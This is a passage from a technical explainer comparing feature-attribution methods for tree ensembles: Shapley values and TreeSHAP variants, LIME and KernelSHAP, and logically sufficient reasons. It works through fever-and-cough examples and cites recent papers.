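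### The properties behind the choice

The main argument for Shapley values is that they alone satisfy three conditions:

- **Local accuracy:** the scores, added to the model's average output, equal its output for the input in question.
- **Consistency:** if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of known features, its score does not go down.
- **Missingness:** a feature that never changes the value function gets a score of zero.

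Path attribution meets the first and third conditions but fails consistency, as the example of the extra 10 points shows. Shapley values handle that example correctly. With v at 25 for no features, 45 for fever alone, 50 for cough alone and 90 for both, fever gets 30 and cough gets 35, up from 30 before its effect grew. Lundberg and colleagues argue that without consistency, a reader cannot safely compare the scores of two features.

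In *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, Laberge and Pequignot (2022) use a more traditional set of conditions, which they illustrate with salaries. Employees who contribute nothing earn nothing, equally productive employees earn the same, and someone who works for two companies earns the sum of both salaries. The last condition, linearity, is important for ensembles because it lets a program calculate the Shapley values one tree at a time and add them up.

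The uniqueness theorem applies only to explanations that assign one number to each feature, and it doesn't specify a value function, so the user must decide whether that form is suitable and which value function to use. Consistency is defined in terms of the value function, so a method can satisfy it even if the value function misrepresents the user's question. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the value function is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley-based explanation.

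Lundberg and colleagues also asked people what they considered a natural division of credit. In their 2018 study, 34 online participants saw the fever-and-cough tree and divided the rise from 20 to 80 points between the symptoms. An equal split was the most common answer. Fewer people favoured fever, which the tree tested first, and fewer still favoured cough, as path attribution does. In a larger exercise in the 2019 paper, 33 people explained the predictions for three patients from each of four small models, and the Shapley methods agreed with the consensus answer in all 12 cases. These results support Shapley values as a fair way to divide credit, but they don't show that the scores help people understand a model too large to read, because the participants could see the whole tree.

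### What happens to an unknown feature

The most common value functions differ in how they fill in a feature that is not yet known. A conditional value function averages the model's output over cases that match the known features. An interventional one keeps the known features fixed and takes the unknown ones from other cases, whether or not those cases resemble the input. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree when the features are independent but generally differ otherwise.

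In the original data the symptoms are independent. Suppose instead that, of every 100 patients, 40 have both symptoms, 40 have neither, 10 have only a fever and 10 have only a cough. The model's average output is now 32. Consider a patient with a fever but no cough, whose score is 0. Among patients with a fever, 80% also have a cough, so when only the fever is known, the conditional method gives an average output of 64. The interventional method draws the cough value from all patients, half of whom have a cough, and gets 40. When only the absence of a cough is known, both methods give 0.

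The conditional value function gives the fever +16 and the absence of a cough −48, while the interventional one gives them +4 and −36. Both pairs add up to −32, as local accuracy requires. The conditional score for fever is higher partly because a fever makes a cough more likely, while the interventional score counts only what the model does with the fever value. Someone who wants to know what a fever indicates in this population may prefer the conditional score, and someone checking how the model uses its inputs may prefer the interventional one.

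### Path-dependent TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP is the name for two algorithms that calculate Shapley values for trees, one for each of these approaches. Path-dependent TreeSHAP estimates the conditional values from the training counts stored in the tree. For a given set of known features, it works as follows:

1. Start at the root.
2. If the feature tested at a node is known, take the branch that fits the input.
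3. If it is unknown, take both branches and average their results, weighted by the share of training cases that went each way.
4. At a leaf, return the leaf's value.

For example, if only the patient's cough is known, half the weight in the fever-first tree goes to the no-fever leaf, which holds 0, and half goes to the cough test, which leads to 80, so the result is 40. Repeating this for every possible set of features would take time proportional to T × L × M × 2^M, for T trees with up to L leaves each and M features. With 30 features, there are more than a billion sets.

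The fast version avoids listing the sets because each leaf's contribution is a simple product. When nothing is known, the leaf with value 80 contributes 80 × ½ × ½ = 20, because half of the cases pass each test. Learning a feature removes its factor of ½ if the patient passes the test and makes the contribution zero if the patient fails. The other two leaves in this tree hold 0, so this leaf alone gives all four values, which are 20 with neither symptom known, 40 with either one known, and 80 with both known.

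As the algorithm moves down the tree, it keeps a separate running total for each possible number of known features, because the Shapley weights depend on that number. The EXTEND operation adds a feature to these totals, and UNWIND removes one. The algorithm uses UNWIND when a path tests the same feature again, and at each leaf to calculate the credit of each feature on the path. The running time is proportional to T × L × D², where D is the greatest depth, so the number of features no longer appears in an exponent.

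With TreeSHAP, Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from a model with 100 features and 1,000 trees, each ten tests deep, in 0.08 seconds. General methods estimate Shapley values by running the model on many altered inputs. The team later calculated that getting low-variance estimates this way would have taken almost two days of processor time for one kidney-disease dataset.

Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, describe the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP as the most widely used, although it can give different scores for trees that compute the same function.

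### Interventional TreeSHAP

The interventional algorithm compares the input with cases from a background dataset, one at a time. Laberge and Pequignot, who published the first detailed proof that it works, describe the result as answering a contrastive question, such as why the model predicts a higher risk of stroke for one person than for another.

The background cases for the fever-and-cough tree can be one patient with each combination of symptoms. The patient being explained has both symptoms and scores 80 points more than the patient with neither. Each symptom raises the score only when the other is present, so each gets 40. Compared with the patient who has only a fever, the cough gets all 80 points, because both patients have a fever. Compared with the patient who has only a cough, the fever gets all 80. Compared with the background patient who has both, the score is the same, so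 each symptom gets 0. Averaged over the four comparisons, each symptom again gets 30.

To find these numbers without trying every combination, the algorithm sends both patients down the tree together. While they take the same branch, it simply follows them. When they part at a feature it has not met before, it explores both branches and notes which patient's value leads where. If it meets that feature again lower down, it keeps to the same patient's value. Suppose a leaf worth w takes a features from the patient and b features from the background case. Each of the a features gains

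w × (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)!,

and each of the b features loses

w × a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)!.

When the comparison patient has neither symptom, the leaf worth 80 has a = 2 and b = 0, so each symptom gains 80 × ½ = 40.

The running time is proportional to T × R × L, where R is the number of background cases. Lundberg and colleagues used 200. The choice of background cases also affects the Shapley values. With a background of only healthy patients, fever and cough would get 40 each from a starting point of 0, instead of 30 each from a starting point of 20. Both results are correct, but they are measured against different backgrounds.

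Because every comparison gives a definite model output, the interventional method can also explain quantities calculated from that output, such as a probability or the model's error. Lundberg and colleagues used it to monitor a model that predicts how long hospital procedures last. They deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The overall error did not reveal the change, but a plot of the error assigned to one of the rooms did. A similar plot exposed a real, temporary fault in the hospital's electronic records that nobody had noticed.

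The SHAP library offers both the path-dependent and the interventional algorithm in TreeExplainer. In 2019 the default was the path-dependent method. Since version 0.47 the default has been "auto", which uses the interventional method if the user supplies a background dataset and the path-dependent one otherwise. Supplying or omitting the background dataset can therefore change what the scores mean, even when the model is the same. The library also has an "approximate" option that runs path attribution, with a warning that it puts too much weight on the lower splits.

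### Faster algorithms and rounding errors

Much of the later work on TreeSHAP aims to make it faster for deep trees. *Linear TreeShap* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reduced the factor D² in the running time to D by treating each path as a polynomial. The results are exact in theory, but *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) reports that rounding errors in computer arithmetic grow very large with this approach.

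The original algorithm can also produce large errors. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) tested Shapley algorithms, including the one in the SHAP library, on an artificial tree with a known answer. When the tree was about 50 levels deep, the errors were too large for the results to be useful. Even on a more realistic model of health-survey data, different Shapley programs disagreed about the order of the ten most important features.

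Wettenstein and colleagues avoid the unstable steps by calculating the same values in a different way. Instead of counting orders, imagine that every other feature is known with probability p, find the average effect of learning feature i, and then average the result over all values of p from 0 to 1. This gives exactly the Shapley value. For fever in the running example, the leaf contributes 20 when nothing is known, learning about the fever doubles that, and learning about the cough would double it again. The fever's score is therefore

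20 × ∫₀¹ (1 + p) dp = 20 × 1.5 = 30.

Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard technique, replaces such an integral with a weighted sum at a few chosen points. It is exact if there are at least half as many points as different features on the path, so one point is enough here. Wettenstein and colleagues found that eight points gave results accurate to the limits of the computer's precision, even in very deep trees. Their results stayed stable in a test where the original TreeSHAP became unstable beyond a depth of 32. On 12 XGBoost models, the new method was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast on an ordinary processor. XGBoost's release notes for version 3.3.0 (June 2026) list it as the replacement for the earlier TreeSHAP code.

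| Algorithm | Growth in running time per explained case | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Original path-dependent TreeSHAP | T × L × D² | Rounding errors in very deep trees |
| Linear TreeShap | T × L × D | Severe rounding errors |
| Quadrature-TreeSHAP with eight points | T × L | Small quadrature error in principle |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | T × L × R | Slow with a large background |

The interventional method is slow because it compares every case with every background case. Explaining 100,000 cases against 1,000 background cases requires 100 million comparisons. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) avoids this by grouping background cases by which tests they pass on the way to each leaf and handling each pattern once. The amount of computation then depends on the sum of the two numbers, 101,000, plus a preparation step. That step grows like 3^D, where D is the tree depth,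 which makes it impractical beyond a depth of about 12. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reduced the growth to roughly 2^D. On a large fraud-detection dataset with trees of depth 12, it cut the time for one task from 58 minutes to less than two, and it can handle depths of up to 21 on a machine with 50 gigabytes of memory.

### What "exact" means

Supporters of TreeSHAP often call its values exact, meaning that the algorithm adds up every term in the Shapley formula instead of sampling some of them. It therefore avoids the sampling error of general Shapley estimators, which can return different scores for the same prediction from one run to the next. Users of those estimators have to check whether they have taken enough samples.

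The claim depends on the value function and, for the interventional method, on the background dataset. In the example with correlated symptoms, +16 and +4 are both exact scores for the same fever. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) is unusually clear about the limits of such guarantees. Its method lets the user set the largest acceptable error for every score, or require zero error, but the guarantee covers only the error from replacing the integral with a sum. It excludes rounding error and the error from using a finite background dataset in place of the whole population.

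The SHAP library checks that the scores add up to the model's output. This can catch programming mistakes and large rounding errors, but it cannot show that the value function suits the user's question, because both pairs of scores in the correlated example would pass. Users also need to know which output the scores add up to, which for an XGBoost classifier is the model's raw score by default. The library can explain the probability instead, but only with the interventional method.

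An exact Shapley value also describes the model's function rather than the tests the model ran. For a patient with neither symptom, the fever-first tree never tests for a cough, so path attribution gives the cough a score of 0. The cough's Shapley value is −10, which makes sense for the function because learning only that the patient has no cough would lower the expected score from 20 to 0. Supporters of the logical view object to the −10 for a different reason, which is that the absence of fever alone guarantees the output.

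Lundberg and colleagues present the scores as a measure of how much each feature matters to a prediction, not as a record of the calculation. They support this claim with the theorem and a benchmark of 21 metrics. For this purpose, it helps that the two symptoms get equal scores when they affect the function's output equally, whichever one the tree tests first.

### Interactions

One number per feature cannot show how features work together. Consider a second model, where the score starts at −40 and each symptom adds 60. A patient with both symptoms scores 80, the average over the four kinds of patient is 20, and the Shapley values are 30 and 30. This explanation is identical to the one for the original tree. But if the cough disappeared, the score would fall to 20 in the second model and to 0 in the original. Someone who thought the cough's 30 points meant that the score would fall by 30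 without it would expect a score of 50, which is wrong for both models.

Lundberg and colleagues respond with SHAP interaction values, which give each pair of features a score of its own. They start from the quantity

Δᵢⱼ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S),

which is the extra effect of learning i and j together, beyond the sum of their separate effects. The interaction value is a weighted sum over all sets S without i or j:

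Φᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (2 (M − 1)!) ] × Δᵢⱼ(S).

The 2 in the denominator divides the effect equally between Φᵢⱼ and Φⱼᵢ. A feature's main effect is its Shapley value minus its interactions.

For the patient with both symptoms in the original tree, Δ is 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20. This interaction is split equally, 10 to each symptom, which leaves each with a main effect of 30 − 10 = 20. In the second model, where each symptom alone has a value of 50, Δ is 80 − 50 − 50 + 20 = 0, and each main effect is 30. Interaction values therefore distinguish the two models, which ordinary SHAP scores could not do. For all four patients in the original tree, they also match the terms of the explainable boosting machine described earlier, because the symptoms in that example are independent.

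Interaction values can reveal patterns that single scores hide. In a model of death rates built from a US health survey, being male always raised the predicted risk, but the interaction between age and sex showed that the difference in predicted risk between men and women changed with age and was largest at about 60. High blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. These patterns describe the model, and finding out whether they hold for the population requires other evidence.

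Interaction values for pairs also have limits. In the earlier example, the risk score is 80 if a patient has an odd number of three symptoms and 0 if the number is even. If each symptom is present in half of the patients, independently of the others, then v for a patient with all three stays at 40 until the last symptom is known and then jumps to 80. Each symptom gets a Shapley value of 13.3. The interaction values assign +20 to each pair and −6.7 to each symptom as a main effect. These values add up correctly, but they spread a three-way effect over single symptoms and pairs, none of which carries any information about the risk on its own.

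Laberge and Pequignot adapted the interventional algorithm to compute an alternative called the Shapley–Taylor index, which defines a feature's main effect as the change in the prediction from learning that feature when nothing else is known. In this example the main effects are zero, as one would hope, but each pair still gets 13.3. Describing the effect properly would require a score for all three symptoms together.

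Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu's quadrature method can calculate interactions among any number of features. In a test on a model of forest cover, it calculated interactions among six features about 1,200 times as fast as an earlier algorithm. The results are harder to interpret than to compute, because any group of features that occur together on a path can have its own score.

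## The case for LIME and other methods that only query the model

TreeSHAP is fast because it reads the splits and case counts stored in the trees, so it works only for trees and requires access to the model itself. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) works with any type of model and only needs to query it. It sends many altered versions of an input to the model, records the outputs and fits a simple model to the results. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME for people who have to decide whether to act on a prediction or deploy a model.

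### One method for any model

Developers often choose between several kinds of model, and a method that works for all of them makes the explanations comparable. A company comparing its boosted trees with a tabular foundation model could use LIME for both, but not TreeSHAP. An outside auditor who cannot see the model can also use LIME, as long as they can submit cases and read the scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues argue that accuracy alone is a poor guide to choosing between models. One of their classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into those about atheism and those about Christianity, and got 94.0% of the test posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those are about atheism. A second version, trained without many of these words, got 88.6% of the test posts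 right, but it did better than the first on a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, scoring 69.0% against 57.3%.

LIME can also explain a prediction in terms of features other than the model's inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a forest of 1,000 trees on product reviews. They represented each review as an average of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A decision path in this forest is a series of tests on numbers that mean nothing to a reader, and TreeSHAP would divide credit for the prediction among the same numbers. LIME instead deletes words from the review and reports which ones affect the output.

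Two of their tests involved trees directly. In the first, they trained decision trees that used at most ten features for any review, and LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those features on average. This is good evidence that LIME finds the right features, but the test didn't check the weights LIME gives them. On the fever-and-cough tree, any method that listed both symptoms would score 100%, whatever weights it gave them.

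The second test simulated a choice between two random forests. The team added ten misleading features that helped predict the outcome in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then picked pairs of forests that were almost equally accurate on the validation data but at least five percentage points apart on the test data. A program simulated the user by marking as untrustworthy any misleading feature that appeared in an explanation, then choosing the forest with fewer suspect predictions. It chose the better forest more often with LIME than with a simpler method that removes features one at a time. A real user would be less certain which features to distrust.

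### An experiment with huskies and wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether people could spot a bad model. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier then labelled 60 more photographs, predicting "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

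The participants, 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning, first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct. In the other two, the model classified a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the parts of each image that had most influenced the prediction, and answered the questions again.

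| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the experiment had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. The flaw was also deliberately simple, since one visible feature accounted for almost all of the model's behavior. The result shows that LIME can expose a crude error to people with some training, but a forest that combines dozens of tabular features is a harder case.

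### How LIME explains one row of a table

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe what the software does with numerical data by default:

1. Divide each feature into four bins, with a quarter of the training data in each.
2. Create artificial cases, 5,000 by default. For each feature separately, pick a bin at random and draw a value from a bell curve cut off at the edges of the bin.
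3. Run the model on every artificial case.
4. Replace each artificial value with a 1 if it is in the same bin as the input being explained, and with a 0 if it isn't.
5. Give each case a weight of exp(−m / 2ν²), where m is the number of zeros and ν is the kernel width, which controls how fast the weight falls with distance.
6. Fit a linear model to the ones and zeros, using these weights, and report its largest coefficients.

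The result is a list of entries such as "age between 37 and 48: +0.12". A feature that is already a category, such as the presence of a fever, needs no bins. LIME draws values for that feature according to their frequency in the training data and records a 1 when a drawn value matches the one in the case being explained.

The linear model is a local surrogate, and LIME chooses it by minimising

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))².

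Here f is the model, g is the surrogate, z is an artificial case, z′ is its version in ones and zeros, and π(z) is its weight. The first term measures how badly the surrogate imitates the model near the input. The second term, Ω, penalises complexity. In the original version, Ω was infinite for any surrogate with more than K features, which kept the explanation short. According to the LIME documentation, LIME now selects up to ten features by default and fits them by ridge regression, which slightly shrinks the coefficients.

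The fever-and-cough tree shows what such a fit can and cannot do. Take the patient with both symptoms, and first give all four combinations of symptoms equal weight. The best linear fit is

−20 + 40 × fever + 40 × cough.

The fit predicts 60 for this patient, while the tree outputs 80. Its other predictions are also off by 20 points, so the mean squared error is 400. Always predicting the average would give an error of 1,200, so the fit has an R-squared (the share of the variation it reproduces) of 1 − 400/1,200, or 2/3. The explainable boosting machine made the same predictions before it had a term for the pair. With LIME's default weights, the fit moves closer to the tree's output for this patient.

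| Patient | Tree | Equal weights | LIME's default weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 80 | 60 | 68 |
| Fever only | 0 | 20 | 19 |
| Cough only | 0 | 20 | 19 |
| Neither | 0 | −20 | −30 |

Each symptom now gets a coefficient of about 49, and R-squared rises to 0.76. The prediction for the patient is still 12 points too low. Unlike Shapley values, LIME's coefficients do not have to add up to the model's output.

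### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee showed in 2017 that Shapley values can come from the same kind of regression. Their method, KernelSHAP, also queries the model from outside and fits a weighted linear model to ones and zeros. A 1 now means that a feature is known, and a 0 means that its value comes from background cases. The quantity to predict is the value function v(S), where S is the set of known features. KernelSHAP uses no bins, and its weights do not measure distance from the input. *Improving KernelSHAP*, a later study of the method, gives the weight of a set S, in a model with d features, as

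(d − 1) / [ N(S) × |S| × (d − |S|) ],

where N(S) is the number of sets of the same size as S (*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020)). With four features, a set of one or three gets a weight of 1/4 and a set of two gets 1/8. LIME's weights rise steadily as a case comes to resemble the input, while these are highest when almost nothing or almost everything is known.

The formula divides by zero for the empty set and the full set, making their weights infinite, so the fit has to match the values of those two sets exactly. Software can use a very large weight instead, such as the million mentioned in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024).

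For the patient with both symptoms, v is 20 when neither symptom is known, 40 when one is known and 80 when both are. The intercept must therefore be 20, and the two coefficients must add up to 60. Splitting them equally gives the smallest error on the two sets with one known symptom, so fever and cough get 30 each, which are the Shapley values. The linear model then predicts 50 when one symptom is known, but the correct value is 40. KernelSHAP's scores can therefore be exact Shapley values even when the linear model they come from fits poorly.

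The scores are exact only if the program evaluates every set of features. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) notes that this can be infeasible with many features. In that case, KernelSHAP samples the sets, and its scores approach the exact ones as the sample grows. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for Shapley values, explains that the sample always includes the empty and full sets. Adding the complement of every sampled set makes the estimates much less noisy.

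KernelSHAP offers little advantage to someone who has access to the trees, because interventional TreeSHAP calculates the same scores from the same background data without sampling. KernelSHAP is useful when the model can only be queried, or when the comparison includes models that aren't trees.

### Straight lines, steps and bins

A tree's output is constant between thresholds and jumps when a feature crosses one. LIME's linear surrogate cannot jump, so with binning switched off it fits one slope across several steps. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, made the steps coarser by rounding everyone's age in six ways, each leaving three, five or ten possible values, before passing it to a random forest. KernelSHAP's score for age changed by more than its normal variation between runs in all six cases, but LIME's in only two. Patel suggests that a line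 fitted across several steps may average them out, though the experiment could not rule out other causes.

Making the neighbourhood smaller does not solve this problem for a tree. If the neighbourhood is so small that no artificial case crosses a threshold, every case has the same output, and the best surrogate is flat, with zero error and all coefficients equal to zero. A useful explanation of a tree has to include cases beyond the nearest thresholds, so someone must decide how large to make the neighbourhood.

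LIME's default bins allow jumps, but at the quartiles of the data instead of the tree's thresholds. Suppose a model outputs 80 for temperatures above 38 °C and 0 otherwise, and the top bin starts at 37.5 °C. If 60% of the artificial values in that bin are above 38 °C, their average output is 48. LIME gives the top bin a coefficient of 48 both for a patient at 37.8 °C, whose score is 0, and for a patient at 39 °C, whose score is 80.

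Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, in general, any two inputs that share a bin on every feature get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model treats them differently. An input just across the edge of a bin can get a very different explanation. When they explained a linear model at a point in the middle of the data, changing from four bins to five reduced every coefficient in the explanation to almost zero, although the model had not changed. More bins describe the input more finely but leave fewer artificial cases in the same bin as it.

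### How local is the neighbourhood?

The default kernel width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. With this width, a case that differs from the input on every feature still gets a weight of exp(−1/1.125), or about 0.41, regardless of the number of features, while a case that matches on all of them gets 1. With ten numerical features in four bins each, only about one artificial case in a million matches on all ten, so a sample of 5,000 will almost never contain one. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) makes the same point more generally, that binning before sampling produces a neighbourhood that is more global than local, and the weights have to compensate.

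A wide neighbourhood can give scores to features that make no difference near the input. For the patient with only a fever, LIME's default weights give the fever a coefficient of about +31. But removing the fever would leave the model's output at 0, because this patient has no cough. The +31 comes from artificial patients who have a cough. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same effect with a tree trained on a function with a single bump. Far from the bump, where the tree was flat, a feature still got a high score if its value lined up with the bump. They don't consider this desirable, but expect it to be less visible with many features, where such alignments are rarer.

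In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) built data for which they knew which features determined the outcome. A tree divided the cases into six groups using the first three of eight features, and a different set of three features determined the outcome within each group. The team trained a random forest and a boosted ensemble on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group. LIME mostly picked the features that separated the groups, and in several groups it missed the features that determined the outcome there. For one case, LIME picked out the three local features when it sampled from a range a tenth as wide.

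Changing the kernel width can even reverse the sign of a coefficient, so that a feature counts for the prediction at some widths and against it at others. Garreau and von Luxburg saw this with a different kind of model trained on wine data. They recommend a large width, which avoids the most erratic behaviour. That advice conflicts with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who recovered the local features only by sampling closer to the input. A wide neighbourhood gives steadier coefficients, but a narrow one describes the model's behaviour closer to the input.

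### Sampling noise and implausible cases

Because the artificial cases are random, two runs of LIME on the same input give different coefficients. Patel found a median rank correlation of 0.944 between the feature rankings from two runs, compared with 0.997 for KernelSHAP. But KernelSHAP used 60,000 model outputs per explanation (1,500 sets, each averaged over 40 background cases), while LIME used 5,000. With both methods, the top three features were usually the same from run to run. More samples reduce this variation, but they cannot correct a badly placed bin or an unsuitable kernel width.

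Consistent explanations can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues could not query COMPAS itself, so they trained a random forest to imitate its risk categories and ran LIME 50 times on each of two people the forest had classed as high risk. LIME consistently selected race, age, prior offences, juvenile felonies and days in jail, and they concluded that COMPAS probably uses demographic features. But LIME was explaining the forest, not COMPAS, so Rudin's objection to ProPublica's linear model applies here too.

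LIME also draws each feature separately, even when features are closely related in the real data, so it might generate a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. KernelSHAP has a similar problem because it combines some feature values from one person with the remaining values from another. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the example of a model whose third feature is the product of the first two. Holding the first two fixed and replacing the third almost always creates a case that cannot exist. A tree still returns an output for that case, from whichever leaf it reaches, and that output affects the explanation. Someone can also build a model that behaves differently on such artificial cases, so that its explanations hide how it treats real ones.

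### How well LIME fits a random forest

To measure the combined effect of these problems, Patel trained a forest of 200 trees to predict whether a person in US census data earned more than $50,000, then ran LIME five times on each of 120 people. With the bins switched off, the median local R-squared was 0.545, and 20.3% of the explanations were below 0.5. With LIME's default bins, the median rose to about 0.62. Both medians are lower than the 0.76 in the fever-and-cough example, where the surrogate was off by 12 points for the patient it was supposed to explain. The figures come from one forest and one dataset, and a surrogate with a low R-squared can still rank the features sensibly. But a user who sees only the coefficients cannot tell that the surrogate misses almost half of the variation. LIME returns an R-squared with every explanation, and Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing people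 this kind of estimate.

Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, measured the error directly on forests of 200 trees, using five datasets on subjects such as diabetes and credit. They compared LIME with two alternatives. LEMON, an earlier method, also fits a linear model but draws its artificial cases from a ball around the input. Their own method, HF-LIME, draws cases the same way but replaces the linear model with a sum of hinge functions, which are flat up to some value and then rise or fall in a straight line. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in the predicted probability, averaged over the five datasets.

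| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| LIME's default | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

At the default width, LIME's surrogate was typically wrong by 30 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from sampling near the input, since LEMON removed about two thirds of the error with a linear model. The hinge functions removed a smaller part. The test somewhat favours the two newer methods, because its cases came from the same kind of ball as their training samples, but that is a reasonable place to test an explanation meant to be local.

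The gain was also measured on the full surrogate, which the user may never see. HF-LIME scores each feature by adding up the coefficients of all the hinge functions that involve it. This sum doesn't show where the hinges are, so it leaves out some of the detail that made the surrogate more accurate.

### Trees as surrogates

A small tree might seem a better surrogate for a forest than a linear model, because a tree's output, like a forest's, changes in steps. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) compares linear surrogates, ordinary trees and neural decision trees on eight datasets. To build a neural decision tree, the method starts with an ordinary tree, replaces each sharp test with a gradual one, and adjusts all the tests together to match the outputs of the model being explained. That model was a neural network, so the results may not carry over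 to forests.

| Surrogate | Lowest R-squared | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary tree | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Neural decision tree | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

No surrogate was best on every dataset. The linear model beat the ordinary tree on two datasets, and on one of them, about house prices, it also beat the neural tree, 0.87 to 0.71. A user would therefore have to check the fit for each model instead of relying on one type of surrogate.

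Bouyahia and Kalogeratos say that a reader can still follow a path through a neural decision tree. But when the tests are gradual, an input goes partly down both branches, so leaves outside the main path can also affect the output. An ordinary surrogate tree gives a single exact path, but that path shows how the surrogate reached its answer, and the forest may have used different tests.

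## The case for logically sufficient reasons

João Marques-Silva, Alexey Ignatiev, Yacine Izza and Xuanxiang Huang apply methods from automated reasoning to machine learning. They want an explanation to guarantee the model's own prediction and to contain nothing unnecessary. The path through a single decision tree guarantees the prediction but often includes unnecessary tests. Surrogate models and Shapley values do not guarantee it, and the group argues that Shapley values can give the most credit to a feature that appears in no explanation that meets both requirements.

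### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Write κ for the model and v for the input. A set X of features is a sufficient reason for the prediction if

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v).

A sufficient reason is minimal if dropping any one feature would mean it no longer guarantees the prediction. The group calls a minimal sufficient reason an abductive explanation, and it explains why the model made this prediction. A contrastive reason, which explains why the model did not make a different prediction, is a minimal set of features that could change the prediction by taking other values while all other features stay fixed.

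Izza and colleagues illustrate both ideas with a textbook tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a post:

- If the post is long, the tree predicts "skip".
- If it is short and starts a new thread, the tree predicts "read".
- If it is short and a follow-up, the tree predicts "read" for a known author and "skip" for an unknown one.

Let x₁ stand for a short post, x₂ for a follow-up and x₃ for a known author. The tree predicts "read" exactly when "x₁ and (not x₂ or x₃)" is true. At the input (1, 1, 1), a short follow-up by a known author, the path tests all three features. But the tree predicts "read" for any short post by a known author, whether or not it is a follow-up, so x₁ and x₃ suffice. Neither is enough alone, because the tree predicts "skip" for a long post by a known author and for a short follow-up by an unknown one. The contrastive reasons are x₁ alone and x₃ alone,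 since changing either one would change the prediction.

Sufficient and contrastive reasons determine each other. A sufficient reason must include at least one feature from every contrastive reason. If it missed one entirely, all the features in that contrastive reason would be free to change, and the prediction could change with them. The minimal sufficient reasons are the sets that meet this requirement but would fail it if any feature were removed. The contrastive reasons are easy to list in a decision tree. Each path that ends in a different prediction gives a set of features on which the input conflicts with the path, and the contrastive reasons are the sets that don't contain a smaller one.

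An input can have several minimal sufficient reasons. In the fever-and-cough tree, a patient with neither symptom has two, the absence of a fever and the absence of a cough. Izza and colleagues mostly study a version limited to features on the decision path. In the fever-first tree, this leaves only the absence of a fever. Their version also takes its conditions from the tree's own tests. In a tree that predicts rearrest, the reason for a 20-year-old's prediction can then be "aged 25 or younger", which is more informative than "aged exactly 20".

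### Dropping features one at a time

To shorten a path to a minimal reason, Izza and colleagues use a simple procedure:

1. Start with all the features on the path fixed and all other features free to take any value.
2. Free one of the fixed features as well.
3. Search the tree from the root. At a test on a free feature, follow every branch. At a test on a fixed feature, follow only the branches that agree with the path.
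4. If the search reaches a leaf with a different prediction, fix the feature again. Otherwise leave it free.
5. Do the same for each of the other features on the path. The features that are still fixed at the end form the reason.

For the short follow-up by a known author, freeing the length lets the search reach the "skip" leaf for long posts, so the length stays. Freeing the thread opens both branches of that test, but both end at "read", one directly and the other through the known author, so the search drops the thread. Freeing the author lets the search reach "skip" again, so the author stays and the result is x₁ and x₃.

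One pass over the features is enough. Freeing more features can only make more leaves reachable, so a feature that was necessary at an early step is still necessary at the end. Each search visits each node at most once, so the total time grows at most in proportion to the number of nodes times the number of features. In the experiments described below, training a tree took 70 seconds on average, and removing the redundancy from its paths took 0.06 seconds.

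When there are several minimal reasons, the order in which the procedure tries the features can affect which one it finds. No feature can be removed from that reason without making it insufficient, but another reason may have fewer features. Finding the smallest one is NP-hard, even for a single tree.

### How often paths contain unnecessary tests

Izza and colleagues trained trees at most six tests deep on 67 public datasets, using Interpretable AI, a commercial program designed to produce readable trees. On average, about a third of the paths in a tree tested at least one feature that was not in the minimal reason.

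| Dataset | Paths in the tree | Paths with an unnecessary feature | Possible inputs that follow such paths | Average share of unnecessary features on those paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (income in a census) | 42 | 33% | 25% | 25% |
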